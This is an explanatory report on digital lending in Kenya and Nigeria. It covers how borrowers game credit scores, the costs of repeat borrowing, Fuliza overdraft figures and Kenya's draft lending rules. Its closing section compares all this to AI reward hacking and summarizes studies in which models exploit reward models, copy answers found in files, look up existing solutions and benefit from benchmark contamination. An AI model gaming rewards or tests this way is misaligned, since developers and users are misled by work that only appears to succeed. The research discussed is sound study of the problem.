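The main results cover only people who later applied for another loan, which could make the loans look much better than they were. Suppose half the approved borrowers gain KSh2,000 a month and half lose KSh2,000, so the average effect is zero. If those who lose money default and never apply again, the measured average effect will be a gain of KSh2,000 a month. Matching people on their original scores doesn't solve this, because approved and rejected applicants may have different reasons for applying again.

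Chen and colleagues therefore checked a second dataset, which the app collected whether or not people applied again. The results for transactions and travel were similar. But this dataset leaves out anyone who deleted the app, and it can't confirm the increase in income.

The income figures come from the loan application, where people hoping for a higher limit have a reason to exaggerate. Some of the extra text messages could also be receipts and reminders from the loans. The researchers note that the lender did not necessarily use these measures in its score, but borrowers may not have known that. If lenders collect a measure of welfare from people who want to borrow, those people can game it for the same reasons they can game a credit score.

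### Why these studies may miss heavy borrowers

People near an approval cut-off are rarely a lender's biggest borrowers. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied a window around the cut-off that contained about 15 percent of M-Shwari's new customers. In a separate sample of nearly 10,000 customers, those inside the window took an average of 6.6 loans over about 13 months, worth KSh3,217 in total. The published averages imply that the rest of the sample took 7.6 loans worth about KSh9,140, almost three times as much.

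Many people in the comparison group also became borrowers. Customers who started below the M-Shwari cut-off could earn a loan limit by saving, and by the time of the survey 21 percent of them had an M-Shwari loan, compared with 34 percent of those who started above it. The study therefore measures the effect of getting access sooner and provides little evidence on the difference between years of borrowing and none.

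An average can also hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose a first loan leaves 90 out of 100 people better off by KSh200 each, while the other ten keep renewing the debt and lose KSh1,500 each. The average borrower gains KSh30. The average gain would be larger if it were measured after three months, before most of the renewals.

Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that their trial can't show what happens to long-term customers. A lender could test this by randomly delaying limit increases for people who have already repaid several loans, then following everyone for a year or more, including those who stop borrowing. This would measure the effects of later limit increases, when debts are large enough to do serious harm.

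### Fuliza's shrinking overdrafts

Fuliza, the M-Pesa overdraft, reaches far more people than any of the loans in these studies. Using Safaricom's results, Sakwa (2026) reports in *Fuliza Skyrockets to 17.7 Million Users While Loan Sizes Shrink by 65%* that between the 2020 financial year and the 2026 one, which ended in March, the number of users rose from 0.7 million to 17.7 million and the average draw fell from KSh622.7 to KSh217.9.

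Sakwa interprets the smaller draws as a sign of deepening poverty, with people overdrawing to get through the day. Real wages fell by 4 percent between 2022 and 2024, new payroll deductions reduced take-home pay, and nearly half the population cannot spend more than KSh387 a day. People Daily's *Fuliza powers Safaricom’s lending growth as disbursements hit Ksh1.47T* instead attributes the smaller draws to more customers using small overdrafts for everyday payments such as transport and food. Someone who pays for everything by phone may often be KSh50 short at the till without being in financial trouble.

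The table shows the last two years of results, as the business site Khusoko reproduces them. The final two rows are calculated from the others.

| | 2025 financial year | 2026 financial year |
|---|---|---|
| Total drawn | KSh981.6 billion | KSh1,465.8 billion |
| Total repaid | KSh996.7 billion | KSh1,487.3 billion |
| Average draw | KSh241.2 | KSh217.9 |
| Distinct customers | 7.9 million | 17.7 million |
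| Draws per customer | 515 | 380 |
| Total drawn per customer | KSh124,000 | KSh83,000 |

The totals are large because customers borrow, repay and borrow again. The Rio Times' *Kenyan Bank Digital Loans Near US$10 Billion* (2026) reports that NCBA's digital lending in the period to the third quarter of 2026 came to 2.3 times the bank's deposits. About 90 percent of that lending was through Fuliza. The average customer borrowed KSh83,000 over the year but never owed close to that amount at once.

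New customers could explain much of the fall in the average draw. If two people each draw KSh600 and four newcomers start drawing KSh100 each, the average drops to KSh267 although nobody has changed their habits. Safaricom's half-year results fit this explanation. Achieng (2025), in *Sh629 billion borrowed through fuliza as users hit 9.1 million*, reports that the average draw rose from KSh236.2 to KSh254.6 in the half-year results published in November 2025. The full-year average was KSh217.9, so the average for the remaining months must have been about KSh197. The reported number of users nearly doubled in those months, but the two user counts may not be comparable because one covers active users and the other distinct customers.

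The growth may continue. *Safaricom Targets Over 1 Million Kenyan Merchants With Fuliza Ya Pochi* (Bwire, 2026) describes an overdraft for small merchants that Safaricom introduced in October. Merchants will probably borrow different amounts than other users do, so if Safaricom counts them together, the average will be even harder to interpret.

How long people stay overdrawn would be a better guide to distress than how much they draw. According to Achieng, Fuliza charges a 1 percent access fee and, after three free days, KSh5 a day on a draw of between KSh101 and KSh500. Someone who draws KSh218 pays about KSh2 if they repay it the next day, but about KSh137, or 63 percent of the amount drawn, if they take 30 days.

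The published totals allow a rough estimate of how long the typical draw lasts. In the 2026 financial year, customers repaid KSh21.5 billion more than they drew, or about KSh3.20 per draw, presumably because repayments include fees. The 1 percent fee accounts for KSh2.18 of that, which leaves about KSh1 for daily charges. Unpaid debts would make this last figure too low, but even if customers never repaid 3 percent of what they drew, the daily charges would cover only a day and a half beyond the free period. Most people must therefore repay within days, which supports the more benign explanation.

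But the estimate is also consistent with a great deal of distress. If one draw in 135 stayed open for a month and customers repaid all the others within the free period, daily charges would still average KSh1 per draw. At the current volume, one in 135 would be about 50 million month-long overdrafts a year.

Quick repayment can also be a sign of trouble. Fuliza collects repayments automatically, so a casual labourer whose daily wage goes to repaying yesterday's overdraft, and who has to overdraw again to buy supper, has a perfect repayment record. Tech-ish (2026) treats Fuliza's ratio of repayments to draws, 101.5 percent, as a sign that credit quality remains healthy, though it notes that there is little independent verification. Readers could distinguish the labourer from someone who was briefly short at the till only if Safaricom published how many days a month customers spend overdrawn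 and how much of their incoming money goes to repayment.

### When repeat borrowing pays only the lender

Suppose the vegetable seller borrows KSh2,000 at 15 percent a month to replace stock that has spoiled. Without the loan she would have lost KSh800 in sales. She repays KSh2,300 on time, but this leaves her short, so she borrows another KSh2,000 the same day. The later loans earn her nothing and only postpone having to manage without the money. Each loan costs the lender KSh100 to fund and administer.

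| Loans taken and repaid | Lender's total profit | Seller's total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | KSh200 | +KSh500 |
| 2 | KSh400 | +KSh200 |
| 3 | KSh600 | −KSh100 |
| 6 | KSh1,200 | −KSh1,000 |
| 12 | KSh2,400 | −KSh2,800 |

The first loan benefits both the seller and the lender. By the third, the seller would have been better off if she had never borrowed, but the lender's profit keeps growing and her record keeps improving. The lender will probably offer her a higher limit, and if she uses it, each renewal will cost her more.

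The example assumes that she can't come up with the KSh2,000 she would need to stop borrowing. If the loans let her expand the stall, twelve of them could be worth far more to her than one, and the lender's records might look the same.

Between April and June 2016, M-Shwari ran a promotion that rewarded customers for saving and for repaying their loans. Bharadwaj and Suri (2020), in *Improving Financial Inclusion through Digital Savings and Credit*, found that it led to a large and lasting increase in borrowing, but that savings rose only during the promotion. The extra loans may have helped the people who took them, but a lasting habit of saving would have made them less dependent on credit.

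### The argument from choice

Defenders of digital credit reply that nobody forces people to borrow, and that the alternatives may be worse. The Nigerian evidence supports them in some ways. In the survey, 94 percent of customers said they did not regret borrowing from the lender. Unlike inexperienced payday borrowers in the United States, applicants also didn't seem to underestimate how likely they were to borrow. On average, they put their chance of borrowing in the next 30 days at 62 percent, but only 42 percent did borrow. Some of that gap may come from people who wanted another loan and couldn't get one.

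Borrowers don't always know what a loan will cost when they take it out. Putman and colleagues surveyed Kenyan borrowers and found that only 40 percent could recall the cost of their last loan to within 5 percent. Most users said they had learned the fee from a receipt after the transaction. Better information might not reduce demand, though. In Malawi, telling people more about the high fees and the risk of default increased it.

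The evidence that these loans replace worse ones is mixed. Nigerians who got a loan borrowed less from informal sources, but they mostly cut back on borrowing from friends and family, which is often cheaper. They may still have preferred paying a lender to owing a relative a favour. In Kenya, M-Shwari loans did not replace other borrowing. People near its cut-off who could not get a digital loan usually went without credit, and in a medical emergency that can be worse than paying 7.5 percent.

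The argument from choice is therefore strongest for a first loan in an emergency and much weaker for a renewal. When the vegetable seller takes her sixth loan, she is choosing between another KSh300 fee and an empty stall, and she may well be right to pay. Her choice shows that borrowing again is better than stopping that day, but it doesn't show that she is better off than if the lender had refused her a second loan.

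## What lenders and regulators do to keep scores informative

Lenders have several ways to limit the damage when borrowers respond to a score, and regulators have begun to require or restrict some of them. Most of these methods aim to keep the score a good predictor of repayment, which doesn't by itself make loans better for borrowers.

### Secrecy, retraining and features that are hard to fake

Lenders usually keep the formula secret and refit it on recent records. Secrecy kept the score more accurate in the Nairobi experiment, where disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. But when the formula and records are hidden, borrowers put effort into habits that may not count, and they can't spot mistakes in their records. In simulations, refitting sometimes never settled on a stable formula, and each new version can lower the credit limit of a borrower who has changed nothing.

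A lender can also rely on features that are hard to fake. Kesari and Verstraete (2025), in *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data*, expect people to game data that they can easily change without changing the quality it is meant to measure. A borrower can switch web browsers in minutes, but nobody would spend years earning an advanced degree to raise a credit score slightly. However, a refused applicant can't do much about a score built on features this hard to change. Borrowers are better served by features that are hard to fake but that they can improve by becoming more reliable.

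The large Nairobi bank that suspected gaming chose a milder remedy, restricting how far account use could raise a customer's borrowing limit. If a bank counted at most 20 transfers a month, for example, two cousins sending money back and forth would gain nothing from the 21st transfer, but the bank could still tell an active account from an idle one.

Mungai (2026), in *Causal credit scoring is here and is the future*, claims that scores built on the causes of repayment would be harder to game because nobody can fake a reason. He cites no test of such a score, and he has an interest in the conclusion because he runs a debt-recovery company and argues that recovery work reveals those causes. Lenders also have to infer a borrower's reasons from features that the borrower may be able to fake. Even if saving makes people more likely to repay, a borrower can look like a saver by depositing money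 borrowed from a cousin.

### Collecting less data

*Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (Rajan and Xiong, 2024) models how much data a lender would use if collecting it were free. A borrower needs money for a project, and "high-type" borrowers are more likely to succeed and repay than "low-type" ones. Borrowers know their type, but the lender doesn't. The lender chooses its data coverage, which is the chance that it uncovers an applicant's digital profile. The profile includes details such as their device, apps and bill payments, and if unaltered, it reveals the borrower's type. Borrowers can pay to make it show the wrong type, and the cost rises ever faster with the chance that this works.

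When a lender checks the profiles of more applicants, weak applicants have more reason to disguise theirs, because a good profile then earns better loan terms. The lender may therefore identify more weak applicants by checking fewer profiles. Suppose 80 percent of weak applicants disguise their profiles successfully when the lender checks every profile, but only 40 percent do when it checks half. Out of every 100 weak applicants, the lender identifies 20 by checking all of them and 30 by checking only 50.

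This works only if applicants can see that the lender is limiting the data it uses. Otherwise, a lender that expects 40 percent of weak applicants to be disguised could check every applicant's data and identify the other 60 percent. Applicants foresee this and behave as if the lender checked everyone. Rajan and Xiong conclude that a rule making lenders disclose how much data they use can benefit the lenders themselves, because it makes their restraint credible.

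In the model, a moderate legal limit on data may change nothing, because the lender already limits itself, but a very strict one can hurt both lender and borrowers. A right to withhold data can help every borrower. Some people withhold their data because they value privacy, and low types can hide among them instead of paying to disguise themselves. The profiles that people share then become more trustworthy, so high types who share theirs get better terms. Measures against fraud can also benefit borrowers as a group, although low types lose.

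Rajan and Xiong point out that borrowers can use generative AI to alter their profiles, just as lenders can use it to assess them. Their example is FraudGPT, a dark-web counterpart of ChatGPT that can produce realistic counterfeit identity cards, invented identities and financial statements. In their model, when manipulation becomes easier, borrowers do more of it and lending becomes less efficient. AI probably helps less with records that another company holds, since a borrower can't use it to add six months of transfers to Safaricom's records. Apps that rely on documents and data from the borrower's phone are therefore more exposed to this kind of manipulation than M-Shwari or Fuliza.

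The model has a single lender and treats all manipulation as deception, so it can't show when disclosure would encourage people to become better borrowers. Rajan and Xiong suggest that manipulation might explain why US subprime mortgage models failed, but the evidence in the original mortgage study, which Rajan co-wrote, didn't fit that explanation.

### Testing scores for gaming

US regulators have said that alternative data (information outside traditional credit reports) should have a "nexus" with creditworthiness. Kesari and Verstraete object that the term is vague and mixes up accuracy with fairness. In January 2025, for example, the US consumer finance regulator issued a rule removing medical debt from credit reports, which a federal court struck down that July. Kesari and Verstraete argue that medical debt probably does predict default, and that the regulator's real objection was to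 penalizing people for falling ill. They want regulators to test whether data predict repayment and how scoring affects people, instead of asking whether the connection sounds plausible.

Their case study is gaming, which they divide into four categories taken from earlier legal work: avoiding being scored, changing one's conduct, falsifying an input, and adding misleading data. Someone might leave their phone at home when visiting a casino, or attach a fitness tracker to a dog. In another example, a rich uncle repays his reckless nephew's loans. The nephew's record is then weak evidence of how careful he is with money, but it still predicts repayment if the uncle will pay again.

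Kesari and Verstraete propose that lenders run "gameability" audits in addition to their existing checks for accuracy and bias, and validate their measures over time instead of just once. Lenders have the before-and-after records needed for such an audit, but outsiders generally don't.

They also argue that features with no obvious link to repayment are harder to game, because people won't guess that they matter. They would therefore let lenders explain such features after discovering them, instead of requiring lenders to justify them in advance. But explaining a feature to applicants can make it easier to game. If a lender tells them that people who buy Christmas wreaths tend to repay, they can buy wreaths just to improve their scores.

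The article contains no measurements of how often borrowers game alternative data, and it cites legal scholars who think the problem is exaggerated. Kesari and Verstraete say that if gaming is too rare to matter, regulation shouldn't focus on deterring it. They think the harm to look for is borrowers getting loans they can't repay.

### Kenya's rules since 2022

Kenya began regulating digital lenders outside the banking system after Parliament changed the law in 2021. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Publication of Regulations for Digital Credit Providers and Commencement of their Supervision* (2022) presents the first rules as a response to predatory practices. *Central Bank rescues borrowers from fangs of digital loan sharks* (Alushula, 2022) reported that the rules banned debt-shaming and arbitrary price changes and limited how much lenders could recover from defaulters.

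Parliament widened the law in 2024 and replaced "digital" with "non-deposit-taking". The Central Bank of Kenya (2025) then drafted new regulations. In May 2026, its *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026) recommended adopting a final version, which would revoke the 2022 rules once published. Business Daily's *Thugge raises compliance fees for non-deposit-taking credit firms* suggests that the bank has since issued the final version. The provisions below come from the 2025 draft, and the final text may differ.

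Under the draft, a lender with more than KSh20 million in initial capital needs a licence, while a smaller one can register under lighter requirements. The central bank had received more than 800 licence applications by July 2026, according to allAfrica's *CBK Licenses 25 New Digital Lenders, Pushes Approved Firms to 252* (2026). Its review had focused on business models, consumer protection and the suitability of owners and managers. Applicants must submit a credit policy and describe their technology, but the draft doesn't require them to show that their scores predict repayment.

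Neither the 2022 rules nor the draft covers banks, so M-Shwari, KCB M-Pesa and Fuliza fall outside both. In *Digital credit providers, regulatory frameworks, and structural power*, Upadhyaya, Weitzberg and Bonyo cite estimates from 2019 and 2020 that Safaricom and its partner banks controlled more than 80 percent of the digital credit market. They interviewed 31 bankers, lenders, regulators and other experts and found no obvious lobbying by these companies. They argue that the government was reluctant to interfere with firms the financial sector depends on. A simpler explanation is that the banks already had a regulator, although that didn't give their phone borrowers the specific protections in the new rules.

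### Stronger identity checks

The draft requires lenders to verify each customer's identity using independent documents. When a customer applies remotely, the lender must also make sure that the identity document belongs to the applicant. *Kenyan digital lenders tighten customer verification as CBK rules bite* (Amadala, 2026) reported in May that lenders were asking borrowers for a national identity card and a live selfie before they could continue to borrow. *Booming digital credit triggers fresh push for fraud control* (Ngugi) reports that lenders are strengthening identity verification and fraud detection.

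In The Standard's *Tala strengthens customer ID checks to protect borrowers from fraud*, a Tala manager calls an identity card and a selfie "the simplest way to protect your account". The checks also help Tala, since a lender can more easily pursue a defaulter whose identity it has confirmed.

Identity fraud is a real problem. Nation's *Stolen identities and shattered lives* cites central bank figures showing 353 fraud cases in 2024 and a 344 percent rise in mobile banking losses, to KSh810.68 million. It also describes the arrest in the town of Molo of six people who had 2,464 identity cards and 3,000 SIM cards. These figures don't show how much of the money was borrowed in victims' names, or whether selfies would have prevented the losses.

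Matching a live selfie to the photograph on an identity card should stop a thief who has only the card. It should also stop someone who has taken over a victim's phone number from borrowing in the victim's name, though not from emptying the victim's mobile wallet. Fewer credit records would describe the wrong person, and fewer victims would have defaults they knew nothing about. But these checks don't stop customers from gaming the score under their own names. As counterfeit documents improve, lenders will need to check identities against an official register instead of judging whether a photograph looks genuine.

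Identity checks also burden honest borrowers. A son who borrows on his mother's SIM card with her agreement may lose access to credit, and so may someone who has lost their identity card or whose phone has no camera. The checks also leave lenders holding images of faces and identity documents that would be valuable to thieves.

### Making stacked loans visible

If the vegetable seller owes KSh2,000 to each of four apps, each app's own records show only one modest loan. A shared credit record can show that she owes KSh8,000. Mondaq's *The Central Bank of Kenya (Amendment) Act 2021* explains that licensed lenders must share both positive and negative information with credit bureaus, subject to data-protection law and the borrower's consent. The central bank has barred unregulated lenders from listing defaulters, after public complaints that they were misusing the system.

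Sharing loan data should help most where people often borrow from several lenders, as customers of one app lender in the competition inquiry did. But a bureau may miss a seven-day loan if lenders report only once a month. The draft also lets each lender decide when a loan counts as non-performing, so a bad record could mean ten days late at one lender and 90 at another.

Since 2022, lenders have not been allowed to report bad debts of KSh1,000 or less. About half of the 2.2 million people with non-performing digital loans in MicroSave's data owed less than $10, then about KSh1,000, so the rule could have spared roughly a million people a bad credit record. But first loans are often smaller than this, so the rule also hides many of the defaults that would most help other lenders judge new borrowers. Someone could default on a KSh900 loan from each of ten lenders without getting a bad record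 at the bureau.

Sharing loan data can also hurt borrowers who are already in trouble. Once lenders can see that a driver is borrowing from one app to repay a KSh2,000 debt to another, the next lender may refuse him, and he then defaults on his last loan. That may be better for him than paying fees indefinitely, but he faces the consequences of default immediately.

### Explaining a refusal

The draft requires lenders that refuse a loan to tell the applicant immediately and give reasons. Kenya Law's *The Banking (Credit Reference Bureau) Regulations* (2020) also provides for notice when an institution refuses a loan or worsens its terms because of credit bureau information.

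The draft's credit-appraisal and consumer-protection parts require lenders to comply with Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, which also applies to banks, but contain no separate rule on automated decisions. Section 35 of the Act gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. The exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's consent, and a lender could probably rely on either. The lender must still notify the person, who can ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that isn't fully automated.

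Explanations could help people game the score, but how much depends on what the lender reveals. In the Nairobi experiment, disclosure meant showing people the whole formula. Suppose the vegetable seller instead receives one of these messages:

| Reason given | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Your score was too low." | Nothing |
| "Your average wallet balance was low." | Save more, or borrow money to raise the balance |
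| "You have not repaid a KSh4,000 loan from March." | Repay it, or report that she never took it out |

The third message reveals little that she could use to game the score, and if she corrects a mistake, the score becomes more accurate. The second message reveals more, especially if refused applicants share what they were told. A lender could limit the loss of accuracy by using strategy-robust rules, which lost less accuracy in Nairobi when they were disclosed.

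In his allAfrica article, Mutiso calls for plain-language reasons, a way to correct data and human review on request. He also wants lenders to keep a register of their models, with a named person responsible for each. He chairs the lenders' association and says its members want higher standards "because the standard is their moat", which means the rules would also protect them from competitors. He would exempt mature, explainable scorecards from the strictest requirements. Such scorecards are easier to inspect, but a borrower who learns how one works can game it more easily.

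The European Union's AI rules class credit scoring as high-risk, but an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Mutiso, who presents the EU as a model, says the rules took effect on 2 August 2026, although the amendment was already in force by then. He also wants lenders to demand error rates for different groups of customers and evidence of bias testing from the companies that sell them scoring systems. These would reveal gaming only if the lender repeated the tests over time.

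### Protecting the score and protecting the borrower

The table gives the likely effects of the main rules in the draft, judging by their wording and the evidence on how borrowers respond.

| Rule | Effect on the score | Effect on borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identities | Fewer records describe the wrong person | Protects victims of theft but excludes some honest borrowers |
| Share repayment records | Reveals debts to other lenders | Can stop debts from piling up, but spreads mistakes |
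| Report no bad debts of KSh1,000 or less | Hides small defaults | Protects access to credit |
| Collect only data reasonably required for the loan | May remove useful features as well as easily faked ones | Protects privacy |
| Don't threaten borrowers or pester their contacts | Could reduce defaults out of anger, or increase others by removing pressure | Prevents harassment |
| Limit interest recovered on a bad loan to the principal still owed | Little direct effect | Keeps a KSh2,000 debt from growing beyond KSh4,000 plus recovery costs |

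Only the first two rules are likely to make scores more accurate, and both also affect borrowers' welfare. The limits on debt collection may instead improve lending by giving lenders more reason to refuse people who would struggle to repay, since a lender that can't frighten borrowers into paying loses more when they default.

Lenders could argue that the data rule allows any data that predicts repayment, because such data is reasonably required for assessing an applicant. The draft clearly bans lenders from messaging a borrower's phone contacts about a late loan, but it is less clear on whether they may use those contacts to calculate a score.

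Another provision would require lenders to give 30 days' notice and get the customer's agreement before raising a credit limit. Someone who takes weekly loans and gets an increase after each repayment can now get six increases in six weeks. If each increase required a separate notice, six would take at least 180 days. Borrowers would have less reason to take loans they don't need to raise their limits, and lenders would see more of their behaviour before offering larger sums. But the delay would also hold back traders who could make good use of a bigger loan, and many customers may agree to every increase without much thought.

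The draft also bans reckless lending and requires lenders to take reasonable steps to assess whether a customer can repay. These provisions come closest to a test of whether a loan is good for the borrower. But a lender could cite a high repayment score as evidence that a customer can repay, even if the customer would have to skip meals to do so.

Lenders must report complaints, the number of loans and non-performing loans to the central bank, but none of these would reveal the hardship of a vegetable seller who keeps renewing a debt she can't afford to clear. The central bank could also ask lenders how many loans people take out within a day of repaying the last one, since lenders already have this information. That count would include her loans, but also those of market women who borrow every morning to buy stock and repay every night. The central bank would still need to ask some of these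 borrowers whether they could manage without the next loan.

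## How far the lending evidence carries over to training objectives for AI

AI developers also optimize a measurable quantity in place of something harder to measure. They want a language model to give good answers, but people can't judge every answer it produces during training. Developers therefore ask people to choose the better of two answers to the same question, and use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. In programming and similar tasks, the reward may come from automated tests instead.

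In this comparison, the language model takes the place of the borrower, and the reward that of the credit score. The counterpart of gaming is reward hacking, in which a model gets a higher reward without producing the result its developers wanted. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the term covers several mechanisms. A model may write answers that the reward model overrates, pass the visible tests without solving the problem, or tamper with the program that scores it. It may also neglect qualities that nobody measures.

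### What happens when training pushes a reward model too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied when a higher reward stops indicating a better answer. They needed quality judgments for a great many answers, and getting them from people would have cost too much. Instead, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of the labels.

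The researchers used the small reward models to improve a language model's answers in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjusted the language model. With both methods, the small reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a decline called overoptimization.

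For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the small reward model becomes misleading. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

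| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing among 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing among 10. In reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets, so the gold score falls more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

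Larger reward models held up better, as did those trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than guessing. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides one. It repeats the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain a reward model could support grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 percent.

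Both studies simulated human preferences, much as most of the credit-scoring studies simulated applicants' responses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the answers people pick and what they want. A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly could still reward answers that only look right, just as a credit score that predicted repayment perfectly could favour loans that borrowers repay by skipping meals.

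### Matching the parts of the two problems

The table sets out the comparison in more detail.

| Lending | Training a model | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the score | Signals a reward model reads, such as an answer's length | Closely, although developers don't choose the signals |
| Manipulation cost | How easily reward can rise without the intended result | Closely, if compared with the difficulty of doing the task properly |
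| Telling borrowers the formula | Letting a model see the scoring program | Plausibly, but the evidence is confounded |
| Retraining the score | Refreshing the reward model with new comparisons | Partly, because developers can also reset the language model |

Reward models respond to superficial signals. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs consisting of a good answer and a "hacked" one designed to score well without being better. The models scored the good answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1 percent of pairs on average. Some did much worse when expressions of uncertainty were removed from the hacked answer, and one scored the good answer higher in only 21 percent of those pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

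Length is another such signal. If longer answers in the training data are usually better, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Developers could correct for length, just as a lender could drop a feature that is easy to fake, but this may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization even in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove it. Developers also have to test a reward model to find out which signals it has learned to reward, whereas a lender can list the features in its formula.

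The evidence on how much effort manipulation takes comes from models that work as agents, running commands and editing files. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models realistic tasks with shortcuts available. One task, finding certain entries in a large log file, took about eight commands to do properly, but in one run OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them in two commands. Across all tasks, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

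Thaman then made the honest work harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. The median successful honest run now took 23 commands instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Even Opus 4.5 reached 1.2 percent, though the increases for models that started near zero are too small to be individually significant. When Thaman instead made the shortcuts harder by restricting access to files and protecting the scoring process, exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

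These results are closer to Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of a student choosing between studying and cheating than to a borrower topping up a wallet. The effort cheating takes matters only relative to the effort studying takes. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Nearly every coding model tested looked for an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems.

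A borrower who sends money back and forth to a cousin expects a higher limit soon, but the models in these tests had finished training and received no reward for taking a shortcut. Gui interprets the behaviour as a habit learned in training environments where the answers were available. If so, fixing today's score would not remove habits learned under an earlier one.

Letting a model see how the scoring works may also matter, as disclosure did in Nairobi. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that hacking was more than 43 times as common on a set of tasks where models could see the entire scoring function as on another set. METR cautions that the first set may also have been harder and that the two sets used different software to run the models, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from disclosure.

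Models can also find a shortcut by trial and error. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let five models play a series of games while remembering the earlier ones. Two never hacked in this setup. The other three often needed several games to discover how, but almost always hacked again afterwards. Borrowers who watch their limits for years have a similar chance to learn, although they get feedback far less often.

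### Refreshing the reward model

A developer can collect new comparisons of a trained model's current answers and use them to train a better reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that, if their formula for reinforcement learning held in every round, splitting the same amount of optimization into k such rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k. The second round would add 0.69βd, but the fourth only 0.29βd.

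Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, again using a larger reward model in place of people. Overoptimization shrank with each round, though the gains levelled off after about three. In the first round, the gold score (the larger reward model's rating) collapsed when training moved the language model far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at that distance. Some overoptimization remained with every method they tested.

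Combining the comparisons from every round worked best. That fits the lending simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, in which retraining on all past data dampened the cycle of bad scores. But Wolf and colleagues found no sustained cycle like this.

One reason may be that the developer could start again with the original language model in each round. Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results this way. When they continued training the model from the previous round, it could not recover after overoptimizing a second time. A lender can't start again, because borrowers remember what they have learned about the score. Developers also get judgements on any answers they choose to test, while a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

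### Benchmarks as targets

AI companies are also scored, through benchmarks that compare their models' abilities. They have good reason to want high scores, which influence customers and investors. A company responding to its scores has interests of its own, as a borrower does, so the comparison with borrowers is closer for companies than for a model in training.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped to create. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months.

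OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required details that were not in the problem description, such as a particular function name. The flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, a model that solved everything else would score about 84 percent, which left little room for genuine progress above the best score.

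The second problem was that the models' training data included answers. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. This gives models an advantage on flawed problems, because their training data may include a detail that the tests require but the description omits. For example, GPT-5.2 passed one such problem by recalling a setting from the software's release notes.

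This can happen without any company cheating, because the problems and their solutions are public and developers train models on large amounts of public code. The case therefore resembles the credit scores that lost accuracy for reasons other than gaming. A rise in the benchmark score could reflect better programming, more exposure to the answers or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

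The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on the page where it reports its own tests. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the later history of each project so that a model can't look up the human solution during the test, but this doesn't stop the model from using solutions it memorized in training. OpenAI recommends using SWE-bench Pro instead, on which it found fewer and milder signs of exposure. A critic published a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* the day after OpenAI's announcement.

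### How borrowers differ from models in training

Borrowers have interests that the lender's accuracy doesn't capture. Someone who inflates a wallet balance may need the loan for a child's medicine, and a stricter score might leave her without it. She also has rights, such as the right to ask for reasons or correct a false record. Closing a loophole in a training environment doesn't cut off anyone's credit, so a good remedy for reward hacking could be a bad lending policy.

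Lending and AI training also differ in who is harmed by a flawed measure. When borrowers game a credit score, good borrowers bear much of the cost. A flawed reward mainly harms the developer and the people who later use the model, who may receive confident but wrong answers, or software that passes its tests and fails in use.

Much of the damage in the lending models came from some borrowers being able to game the score more easily than others. Reward-model experiments usually train one language model at a time, so no equally good model loses out because it is worse at gaming the score. The differences are instead between answers, because padding or false confidence raises some answers' scores more than others.

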